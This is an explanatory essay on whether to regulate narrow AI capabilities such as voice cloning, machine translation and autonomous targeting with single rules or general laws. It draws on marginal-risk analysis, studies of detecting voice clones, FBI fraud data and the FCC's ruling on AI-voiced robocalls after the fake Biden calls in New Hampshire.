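# Regulating Narrow AI Capabilities Before General AI: Voice Cloning, Translation, Autonomous Targeting and the Choice Between Single Rules and General Laws

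## Narrow capabilities, general AI and two ways to regulate

Regulating narrow AI capabilities means writing laws for particular things AI systems can do, such as copying a person's voice, translating a document or choosing a target for a weapon. The alternative is one law for AI as a whole. The European Union has a single broad statute, China has issued a series of narrower rules, and the United States has some of each.

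The narrow approach exists because software gained these abilities before AI could match people across the board. Software could imitate a voice and produce a passable translation years before the head of a chip company announced that general AI had arrived. Each ability changed what a fraudster, a hospital or an army could do, and lawmakers had to decide whether the change required a new rule and, if so, what the rule should cover.

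### Capabilities, systems and models

A component capability is one thing an AI system can do that changes risk by itself, whether or not the system can do much else. Voice cloning software, for example, uses a recording of somebody speaking to generate new speech in the same voice, which can help a caller pass for the victim's daughter even if the software can do nothing else. The main risk from machine translation is error, such as a wrong dose in the translated instructions that a patient takes home. Target selection, in which software picks the person or vehicle that a weapon will strike, is also a component capability, and its errors can kill people.

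A capability is different from the software that has it. A task-specific system is an AI system that developers build and train to do one defined task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, supervised learning. Developers collect examples that pair an input with the correct answer, adjust the system until it reproduces those answers, and hope that it will do as well on new inputs. They then test it on examples they held back. Because the task is fixed, the test is easy to choose, and a second tester with the same data should get the same result.

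A general-purpose model, such as those behind today's chatbots, can perform many tasks and is not trained for any single one. Developers take a very large body of text, hide words in it or cut it off partway, and train the model to predict what is missing. This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Predicting the missing text well requires an internal representation of language, which also turns out to be useful for tasks the model was not trained to do. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to understanding meaning. The EU's AI Act mentions self-supervision and scale in its definition, but its legal test is "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks.

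The two also differ in how they are adapted to new uses. A company that wants a task-specific system to do a different job will usually rebuild it from scratch. With a general-purpose model, the company can fine-tune the existing model, which means training it a little further on new material, without knowing how the original developer made it. The original developer may not know what the new version is for.

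Narrow and general AI can have the same capability. A company may train a translation system only on paired English and Spanish sentences, while a nurse may paste a discharge sheet into a chatbot to translate it. Either translation can harm the patient, but a law that ignores the difference between the systems can still be badly written. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, and then required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring system with a known list of inputs, but very little sense for a chatbot.

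General AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. This definition covers both how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

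### Why "before general AI" is a disputed description

AI abilities improve at different rates. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the choice of tests alone can't easily explain so large a gap.

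Training accounts for part of the unevenness. Supervised learning works where there are already many examples with right answers, and recorded speech and texts in two languages are plentiful. For the newest models, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky offers the related explanation that current methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A computer can check a proof line by line, for example, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a diplomatic judgement is sound. This explanation is plausible and fits the scores, though nobody has established it by experiment.

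An ability can also arrive all at once. The ARC Prize organisation runs a test, ARC-AGI-3, that drops a model into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. In the spring of 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put the new model at 62.7% with the standard testing software, and at 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. (The distance between 62.7 and 99.9 is worth remembering too. How capable a model is depends partly on what somebody wraps around it.)

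The strongest models of late 2026 do work that few people can do. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library then verified the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among several results from a ten-day period, including solutions to a run of combinatorial conjectures, some by a 16-year-old using an AI pipeline on her laptop. People still chose the problems and supplied the opening strategies.

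Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September that general AI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), had concluded earlier that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of general AI to the first language models.

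On the other side, two researchers who used the term long before companies adopted it are unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Much of the disagreement depends on what each person requires of the term. If breadth is enough, the question was settled some years ago, but it is still open if general AI must also learn as efficiently as a person does or show creativity.

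Regulators can leave the argument unsettled, since victims of voice-cloning fraud lose the same money whichever side is right. A law that took effect when general AI arrived would be unworkable, because no court could determine the date.

### Capability rules and general frameworks

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, distinguishes between vertical and horizontal approaches to AI regulation. In a vertical approach, lawmakers write separate regulations for different applications or types of AI. In a horizontal approach, they write a single comprehensive regulation to cover the many effects AI can have. A capability rule is a particularly narrow vertical rule, written for one component capability. It may apply to the tool, its user or its output. A general framework, the standard horizontal instrument, covers AI across capabilities with common categories and duties.

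China's regulation of "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, includes a capability rule that requires providers to get a person's consent before their technology manipulates that person's image or voice. The EU's AI Act, the leading general framework, sorts uses of AI by level of risk, imposing heavier duties as the risk rises and banning uses at the highest level.

Other writers use other names for roughly the same divide. Park (2024), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, prefers "context-specific" to "vertical", and lists "modular", "sectoral" and "unbundled" as further alternatives. Park classes the United States, Britain, Israel and Switzerland as context-specific and China as only "potentially" so, whereas Carnegie treats China as the main example of the vertical approach. They differ partly because Park has in mind rules for a use, such as hiring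 or lending, and China's rules often start from a technique.

The two approaches rest on different views of where harm comes from. When the European Commission prepared the AI Act, it thought high-risk AI systems shared certain causes of harm, namely opacity, complexity, some autonomy, continual change and dependence on data. If that is right, one package of duties makes sense. Supporters of the context-specific approach think that AI mostly reproduces problems each field already had, so a discriminatory hiring tool has more in common with a discriminatory manager than with a faulty self-driving car. Park sides with them. Their view looks stronger for a capability such as voice cloning, where the harm is impersonation and has little to do with opacity or data dependence. It looks weaker where the same flaw, such as an output that nobody can explain, appears in lending, policing and medicine.

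No government relies purely on one general (horizontal) law or on separate (vertical) rules for each use. Several of China's vertical rules share a registry of algorithms, and the EU leaves much of the detail of its horizontal law to standards bodies that work field by field. Carnegie concludes that neither approach works alone, because a purely horizontal law cannot be specific enough and many unconnected vertical rules are hard to comply with.

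Lawmakers can also write technology-neutral rules, which forbid or require a result without naming the technology used to reach it. An ordinary fraud statute, for example, covers both callers who imitate a voice and callers who clone one, without amendment. British policy partly follows this approach. A 2023 government white paper, quoted by Park, promised to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate" and declined to assign rules or risk levels to whole technologies, but such a policy still has to define AI. Wang and colleagues similarly advise, from an American perspective, targeting uses and effects and limiting technical specifications. How far technology-neutral rules can go is disputed, and depends a good deal on whether the old rule actually covers the new conduct.

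### Two problems of timing

The British historian of science David Collingridge set out the older problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once people do know the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

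*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains what drives each half of Collingridge's dilemma. A new technology keeps changing, and its effects become clear only after people have deployed it at scale and adapted their habits to it. By then, its owners, customers and employees want it left alone. The article argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than Collingridge suggested. Civil nuclear power, the favourite example of an uncontrollable technology in the 1970s, has done far less harm than its critics expected, because plants have several layers of safety equipment and competent organisations run a small number of sites. Other risks proved manageable because only the technology was new, as when a new factory process emits pollutants that chemists already understand.

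The article is mainly about environmental and safety risks, so applying it to AI takes some inference. Voice cloning rates well on knowledge because, although the technology is new, impersonation is an old harm. It rates badly on control because anybody can run the software on a laptop, whereas the world has only a few hundred power reactors. General-purpose models fare worst. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the cases that regulators have handled least well, and that description fits chatbots closely. This is one reason to start with single capabilities, whose effects are at least observable.

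Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but skip his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, stopping any one technology from becoming entrenched, and favouring decisions that people can reverse when they turn out wrong. In legislation, that might mean a short statute with a list that an agency can amend.

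The newer worry is the pacing problem, in which law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts wait for somebody to sue. Some activities then fall under rules that no longer fit, and others under no rules at all. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume uses privacy law to show how rules stop fitting. Drafters describe the technology as it exists at the time, and their wording no longer covers it once it changes. A capability rule is clearly vulnerable to this. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 took less time than many legislatures need for a single bill.

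Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem overlap but need different solutions, although Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem but still wouldn't know what to forbid in a technology's first year, while one with perfect foresight might still take six years to pass the bill.

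A regulator facing a new capability therefore has several jobs, in rough order. The first is to estimate how much harm the capability adds beyond what people could already do without it. The second is to check whether existing law already applies, as with AI voices in phone calls. If a use is worth keeping but risky, as machine translation is, someone has to set the conditions for it. If lawmakers want a ban, such as the EU's on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, someone has to define the banned software without including software that should stay legal. The next step is to decide whether the toolmaker, the user or the platform that carries the result must act. Autonomous targeting needs separate treatment because the government is itself the customer. The last step is to decide whether to keep adding rules for single capabilities or adopt a general framework,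 and what to do when many capabilities arrive together in one general-purpose model.

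## Measuring what a new capability changes

Marginal risk is analysts' term for the harm that a capability adds. Criminals rang grandparents and pretended to be a grandchild in trouble long before software could copy the grandchild's voice. A rule about voice cloning can prevent only the harm that cloning adds to this fraud, so a regulator needs a rough idea of how large that added harm is.

### The marginal-risk method

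*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to estimate what a new capability changes. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about open models, which anyone can download, so they adapted a threat-analysis procedure from computer security. The procedure works just as well for a single capability.

The analyst starts by describing the harm in enough detail to study it, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. For example, someone with a laptop copies a teenager's voice from an online video and asks her grandfather for bail money. "Voice cloning helps fraudsters" is too vague. The analyst then establishes a baseline by asking how often this kind of fraud happened before voice cloning and what kept it from happening more. The grandfather could always hang up and call his granddaughter,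 his bank might query the transfer, and fraud was already a crime.

Next, the analyst identifies the cost or skill that the capability removes. Imitating a particular teenager's voice used to take a skilled mimic. ElevenLabs, a speech-software company, sells instant voice cloning for as little as five dollars a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The analyst then subtracts the effect of defenders' responses, such as families agreeing on a password or banks delaying a payment, and writes down the assumptions behind the estimate.

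How much risk a new capability adds can depend on how well defenders can respond. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws in software, because automated tools already did this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but the new models let people without any skill make them, and victims had no good defence. Both judgments date from February 2024, and the one about software assumed that better models would not give attackers an advantage over defenders. Models have improved so much since then that the software analysis needs redoing before anyone cites its conclusion.

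Few analysts measure what a new capability changes. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their own procedure and found six incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A scam call pays when

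success rate × loss per victim > cost per call

Suppose one scam call in 500 succeeds and each victim loses 2,000 dollars. The average call then brings the scammer 4 dollars. If a human caller's time costs 5 dollars a call, the scheme loses money. With automated speech at 20 cents a call, it makes a profit of 3.80 dollars a call with the same script and the same victims.

| Situation | Success rate | Loss per victim | Value of a call | Profit, human caller | Profit, automated speech |
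|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2% | $2,000 | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $3.80 |
| A cloned voice doubles the success rate | 0.4% | $2,000 | $8.00 | $3.00 | $7.80 |
| Public warnings halve the success rate | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2.00 | −$3.00 | $1.80 |
| Banks hold each loss to $90 | 0.2% | $90 | $0.18 | −$4.82 | −$0.02 |

Automation lowers the cost of a call, while cloning raises the success rate, in this example by enough to make even human callers profitable. Cheap calls are also hard to discourage. Calls that cost 5 dollars are profitable only if more than one in 400 succeeds, but at 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. Warnings that halve the success rate therefore leave the automated caller comfortably in profit.

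To estimate the harm from this, the analyst needs the number of extra calls. If automation adds a million calls, 2,000 people lose a total of 4 million dollars. If warnings halve the success rate, the marginal harm is 2 million dollars.

For written scams, 20 cents is probably too high. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten off-the-shelf language models play a seller who offers free patio furniture online and pockets a delivery fee of up to 70 dollars. All 1,200 conversations cost at most 18 dollars, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, the scam breaks even if about one buyer in 4,700 pays the full fee. In the experiment, 61% paid, but the buyers were also models, so that figure doesn't show how people would behave. The cost is more informative, although a real scammer would also need fake accounts and listings. Grok 4.7 refused every time, but that doesn't protect buyers if the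 scammer can switch to one of the other nine models.

The 5 dollars for human labour is harder to defend. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds where gangs run romance scams. Most were trafficking survivors who had been forced to write to victims. Automation saves such a gang less in wages than it would save an ordinary employer, though compounds are expensive to run and police can raid them. In one division of about 300 people, 87% made first contact or built trust, work that is mostly writing messages and that a language model could take over.

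Gressel and colleagues also compared a language model with a human, which estimates of marginal risk require but rarely include. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with one of each, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. The sample was tiny, and doing what a chat partner asks in an experiment is very different from sending them your savings. Still, the result suggests that automation may raise the success rate of scams as well as cut their cost.

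### Can listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one?

Voice cloning would add little to a scammer's success rate if people easily recognised the clones. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans and tested 604 listeners in two experiments. In the first, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. For clips of two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" 11% of the time. In the second, listeners knew that some clips were artificial and judged which ones were. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing.

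The matching experiment is closer to fraud, because a worried grandfather is listening for his granddaughter and not for signs of software.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. In one of their experiments, 50 British listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. Artificial voices that imitated nobody in particular were much easier to spot. Listeners labelled 81% of the same human recordings as human when the alternative was one of these generic voices, but only 62% when it was a clone. A detection rate from one experiment therefore may not apply to another that uses different voices.

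The largest study is an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report that players caught 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a 2021 version with older systems. Accuracy on real voices fell much more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. That is plausible, though some of the fall may come from the choice of recordings. If they are right, cloning also does harm that fraud totals leave out, as when a grandfather hangs up on a granddaughter who really is in trouble.

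Listeners do worse in smaller studies. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played scam-call scripts to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% of clips correctly. The study used just two artificial voices, neither of them a clone of a real person, so the exact figure means little. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the artificial parts of recordings, and these listeners detected fully artificial speech less often than chance. The review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in many studies, but it includes one in which listeners had only a 37% success rate at recognising a clone of a professor they knew. The evidence supports the conclusion of *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) that unaided hearing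 is not enough under realistic conditions.

In most of these experiments, listeners sat at a computer and knew to expect fakes, so they probably detected them better than someone who answers a bad line in a panic would. But grandparents also paid callers who sounded nothing like the grandchild. The marginal effect of cloning is the difference between how often people pay with and without a cloned voice, and none of these experiments measured it.

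Software does better than people, at least on familiar speech systems. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, although its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer kinds of speech system. On a telephone network where one call in 10,000 was fake, a detector with 94.5% accuracy on both genuine and fake calls would flag about 580 genuine calls for every fake one it caught.

### Translation and the cost of entering a language

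Translation software increases the number of people a scammer can reach. Before making a single call in a new language, a gang needs people who speak it and a script that sounds right. It pays that fixed cost once, however many calls it makes, so entering the language is worthwhile when

number of calls × (value of a call − cost of a call) > cost of entering the language

In this illustration, each automated call earns 3.80 dollars. If finding and training speakers costs 50,000 dollars, the gang must make more than 13,000 calls to recover it, which is easy in Spanish but unrealistic in a language with a few thousand speakers. If software does the job for 500 dollars, 132 calls are enough. The expense of finding and training speakers unintentionally protected people who speak small or difficult languages, and cheap translation removes that protection. Translation errors restore little of it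 because a clumsy sentence loses the scammer only one call, whereas in medicine a mistranslated dose can injure a patient.

Japan is a good place to look for this effect because it is rich and few foreign criminals write good Japanese. Proofpoint, an email-security company, counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025, compared with 100 to 200 million a month before 2025. Of the 240 million it analysed, 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Over 80% of global scam emails targeted Japan in May* (2025). Proofpoint blames generative AI. "That barrier that Japan used to have is no longer," its executive Ryan Kalember told reporters, as quoted in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*. Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui showed in *PhishLLM* that language models can be prompted to write realistic phishing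 emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords) in Japanese.

The timing fits the explanation less well, because the rise began around February 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the scams aimed at Japan also used a Chinese-language crime kit, and ready-made kits make phishing easier to start without any help from AI. During the Lunar New Year holiday of February 2026, phishing emails to Japan fell from 1.3 million a day to about 350,000, according to ThreatCluster's *Phishing Attacks Against Japan Drop Over 70% During Lunar New Year Holidays* (2026). People evidently still run the campaigns, since fully automated ones would have had no reason to slow down for the holiday.

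Proofpoint's counts are also hard to reconcile. The emails it analysed in May 2025, less than a third of that month's total, included about 6 million a day aimed at Japanese speakers. Even that partial count is several times the normal rate it gave for early 2026. A regulator would have to ask whether attackers sent fewer emails or Proofpoint counted differently.

The number of phishing emails sent also doesn't measure how much money people lose. In *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails*, Duncan (2026) describes getting such messages for at least a year despite not being Japanese, and ordinary spam filters caught all of them. Filters may be weaker elsewhere, since Meléndez and colleagues note that most research on detecting AI-written phishing concerns English. Japan alone can't settle whether the translation theory is right. A better test would compare many languages to see whether fraud grew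 fastest where translation software had improved most.

### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims through a website. Its 2025 annual report, published in April 2026, was the first to detail losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

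Investment fraud accounts for 632 million of the 893 million. Scams in which a caller poses as a relative in distress, the classic use of a cloned voice, dominate public discussion but account for just over 5 million. The total cost of voice cloning is higher, because cloned voices are also used in fake celebrity endorsements and in fraud against companies.

The FBI applies the tag "AI Related" when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The tag therefore misses victims who never realised that a voice was artificial. It could also include somebody who lost money to a fake fund promising AI-powered trading, even if the criminals used no AI. Nobody knows which of these errors is bigger.

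The FBI says that many victims do not realise AI was involved, because AI-related investment losses are far below the 8.6 billion dollars lost to investment fraud overall. The gap doesn't show that, since it would also appear if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

The average loss was about 40,000 dollars for AI-related complaints and 20,699 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from investment frauds, which make up a large share of the AI-related complaints and always have high losses. Among romance scams, the AI-related complaints had the lower average, roughly 30,000 dollars against 40,000.

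Under-reporting is a much larger problem. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as 195.9 billion dollars in 2024, a figure cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). Victims reported 16.6 billion dollars in losses to the FBI that year. The two agencies don't count exactly the same crimes, and 195.9 billion is the top of the range, but the gap is far too wide to treat the FBI's figures as a measure of total fraud losses.

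The FBI also has no earlier AI figures for comparison, because it did not track the category in 2023 or 2024. Total losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before chatbots were common, and by between 21% and 33% in each year since. AI may have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, or it may have made little difference. Annual totals can't show which, because nobody can observe what losses would have been in 2025 without AI.

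### Acting on weak evidence

Waiting for good evidence would be a mistake, because next year's complaints will have the same faults as this year's. A regulator can start with measures that work whether or not AI caused the fraud. In the worked example, capping each loss at 90 dollars defeated both the human caller and the automated one, so nobody had to know which calls used AI. Delaying large transfers to new recipients would work in a similar way. Making banks refund victims might too, since it gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a Senate investigation into the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment service. In 2023, when scammers had tricked customers into paying, those banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time.

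Rules on the cloning tools themselves need stronger evidence because they also burden legitimate users. Lavan and colleagues mention people who have lost their speech and use software to talk in something like their old voice. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no step for weighing such benefits against the risk, so the regulator has to add one. Moderate evidence could justify a safeguard that adds little burden, such as requiring companies to check that a speaker consented before cloning the voice, but not a ban on the software.

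Regulators can also improve the evidence. IC3 could ask every victim of impersonation whether they recognised the voice and how they later learned that it was false, instead of relying on victims to mention AI. An agency could repeat one listening experiment every year, over a telephone line, with clones of people the listeners know. A larger version of Gressel's comparison, with skilled human callers and cloned voices making the same harmless request, would be better still because it would measure the difference in their success rates, which is missing from the current evidence.

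*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes explicit triggers for repeating a comparison, along with continued monitoring after the most capable models are released. A regulator could borrow the idea by announcing in advance which result would tighten a rule and which would end it. This fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions, and the estimates will go out of date quickly. Defenders have begun using AI agents that pose as victims to gather intelligence on scammers, and scammers can respond with agents that screen them out. An estimate of how much defenders can prevent may be wrong within a year, so any rule that relies on one should include a date for remeasuring it.

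## Checking whether existing law already applies: AI voices in phone calls

Once a regulator has a rough estimate of the harm a capability adds, the next step is to look for a law that already covers that capability. Applying an old statute can take weeks, while passing a new one often takes years. But the old statute's wording may not fit the new capability, and a court may later reject the regulator's interpretation.

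In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, declared that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. The FCC, a criminal jury and a federal judge then each considered one notorious set of calls, leaving a good record of what the 1991 law could and couldn't do.

### The fake Biden calls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign urging voters to write in Biden's name.

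Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he wrote the script, and an acquaintance used ElevenLabs' software to turn it into a recording for $150. Kramer chose a local number because he thought people would be more likely to answer. By 7:12 that evening a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, had placed 9,581 calls. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), the company had also suggested a closing line telling people to call Sullivan if they wanted no more calls. Lingo Telecom, which put several thousand of the calls onto the public network, vouched for the false number at the highest level of the industry's authentication system without verifying it.

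### What the FCC decided

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calling a home "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's "prior express consent", unless an exemption applies. A parallel ban covers mobile phones. Congress defined neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice".

The FCC had asked for comments on AI calls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general replied that any AI-generated human voice should count as artificial. The commissioners agreed in their ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which they adopted on 2 February and released on 8 February, 18 days after the Biden calls.

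The commissioners started from the statute's words, writing that a cloned voice message is artificial "because a person is not speaking" it. A federal appeals court had described artificial voices in much the same way in 2023. They then turned to the law's purpose. Congress had found in 1991 that people regard automated calls as a nuisance whatever the message and whoever is calling, and an AI voice does not change that. Finally, the commissioners relied on their own 2020 ruling about soundboards, which let a human agent hold a conversation by playing recorded clips. That ruling held that the agent's presence did not exempt the call, so a company could not escape the ban by arguing that its software was as good as a live agent. No commenter opposed the conclusion.

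Anyone who places a call with an AI voice therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption. The FCC's rules require written consent for advertising and telemarketing calls. The message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and a marketing call must also offer a way to opt out of future ones. The headline of an FCC (2024) press release, "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", overstates the ruling. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024) corrected similar media reports, noting that the ruling does not ban AI. A pharmacy, for example, can still use an AI voice to phone customers who have agreed to its calls.

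The commissioners could act this fast because they issued a declaratory ruling, which clarifies existing law and here took effect at once. To make a new rule, the agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* notes that the November inquiry had proposed no rules, which is why the commissioners described themselves as "confirming" what the TCPA already meant. The strength of the ruling therefore depends on how sound their reading of the 1991 text is.

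Several parties can enforce it. The FCC can fine callers and act against carriers that pass on illegal calls. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, which a judge can triple if the caller acted knowingly. State attorneys general can also bring cases, and they gained the most from the ruling. Previously they had to go after the scam that a call led to. Now using an AI voice without the recipient's consent is itself a violation, and no one has to prove that a victim lost money.

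### What enforcement achieved

Four sets of proceedings followed the New Hampshire calls. Only the voters' lawsuit used the ban on artificial voices.

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, which he refuses to pay |
| FCC against Lingo | Duty to verify caller ID | $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges |
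| Three voters and the League of Women Voters against Kramer and three companies | Voting Rights Act, TCPA, two state election laws | $7,500 per voter from Kramer and a nationwide injunction; the companies settled |

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids displaying a misleading number in order to defraud or cause harm. That offence doesn't depend on what the caller says, so Kramer could have received the same fine if he had used a human impressionist. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) confirms that neither his penalty nor Lingo's rested on the AI voice. The false number was easier to prove, and relying on it let the agency avoid an awkward question about political calls.

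The FCC's guidance allows political campaigns to make recorded calls to landlines without prior consent. The three voters who sued all received the fake Biden call on a landline. In March 2025 the New Hampshire court declined to decide whether the exemption applied, because even exempt calls need a working opt-out, and telling people to ring Sullivan plainly did not provide one. An impostor who included a proper opt-out might have had a reasonable defence, even under the FCC ruling that calls like this one had hastened.

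A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). They also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not declared his candidacy in New Hampshire and the message never named him. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but both arguments concerned whether older statutes covered an unusual set of facts.

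Kramer never appeared in the voters' lawsuit, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended judgment against him, and the district judge accepted the recommendation that November. Each voter was awarded 7,500 dollars, including 1,500 under the TCPA. At the TCPA rate, 9,581 calls would have cost Kramer more than 14 million dollars, but only three recipients sued, all of whom had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway.

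Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine. The Center Square still described him as refusing in November 2025, and nobody appears to have reported a payment or a collection suit since. He has less reason to pay now than in 2024. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*, which concerned fines for mishandling customers' location data. The justices upheld the FCC's power to impose fines, but only because a fine creates no enforceable debt by itself, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. If the target refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case again, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The department would have an easier job than New Hampshire's prosecutors, because civil cases need less proof and Kramer has admitted choosing the number deliberately,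 but it would still have to show that he meant to defraud or harm somebody.

### What the ruling does not reach

The ruling applies to phone calls but not to the voice cloning that precedes them. Under the TCPA, the 150-dollar recording was lawful until Kramer used it in a call, and he could have posted it online without breaking that law. The ruling also doesn't cover fake celebrity endorsements in online videos. Regulating cloning tools or copied voices requires a different kind of law, such as the proposed federal NO FAKES bill or the voice laws some states have passed.

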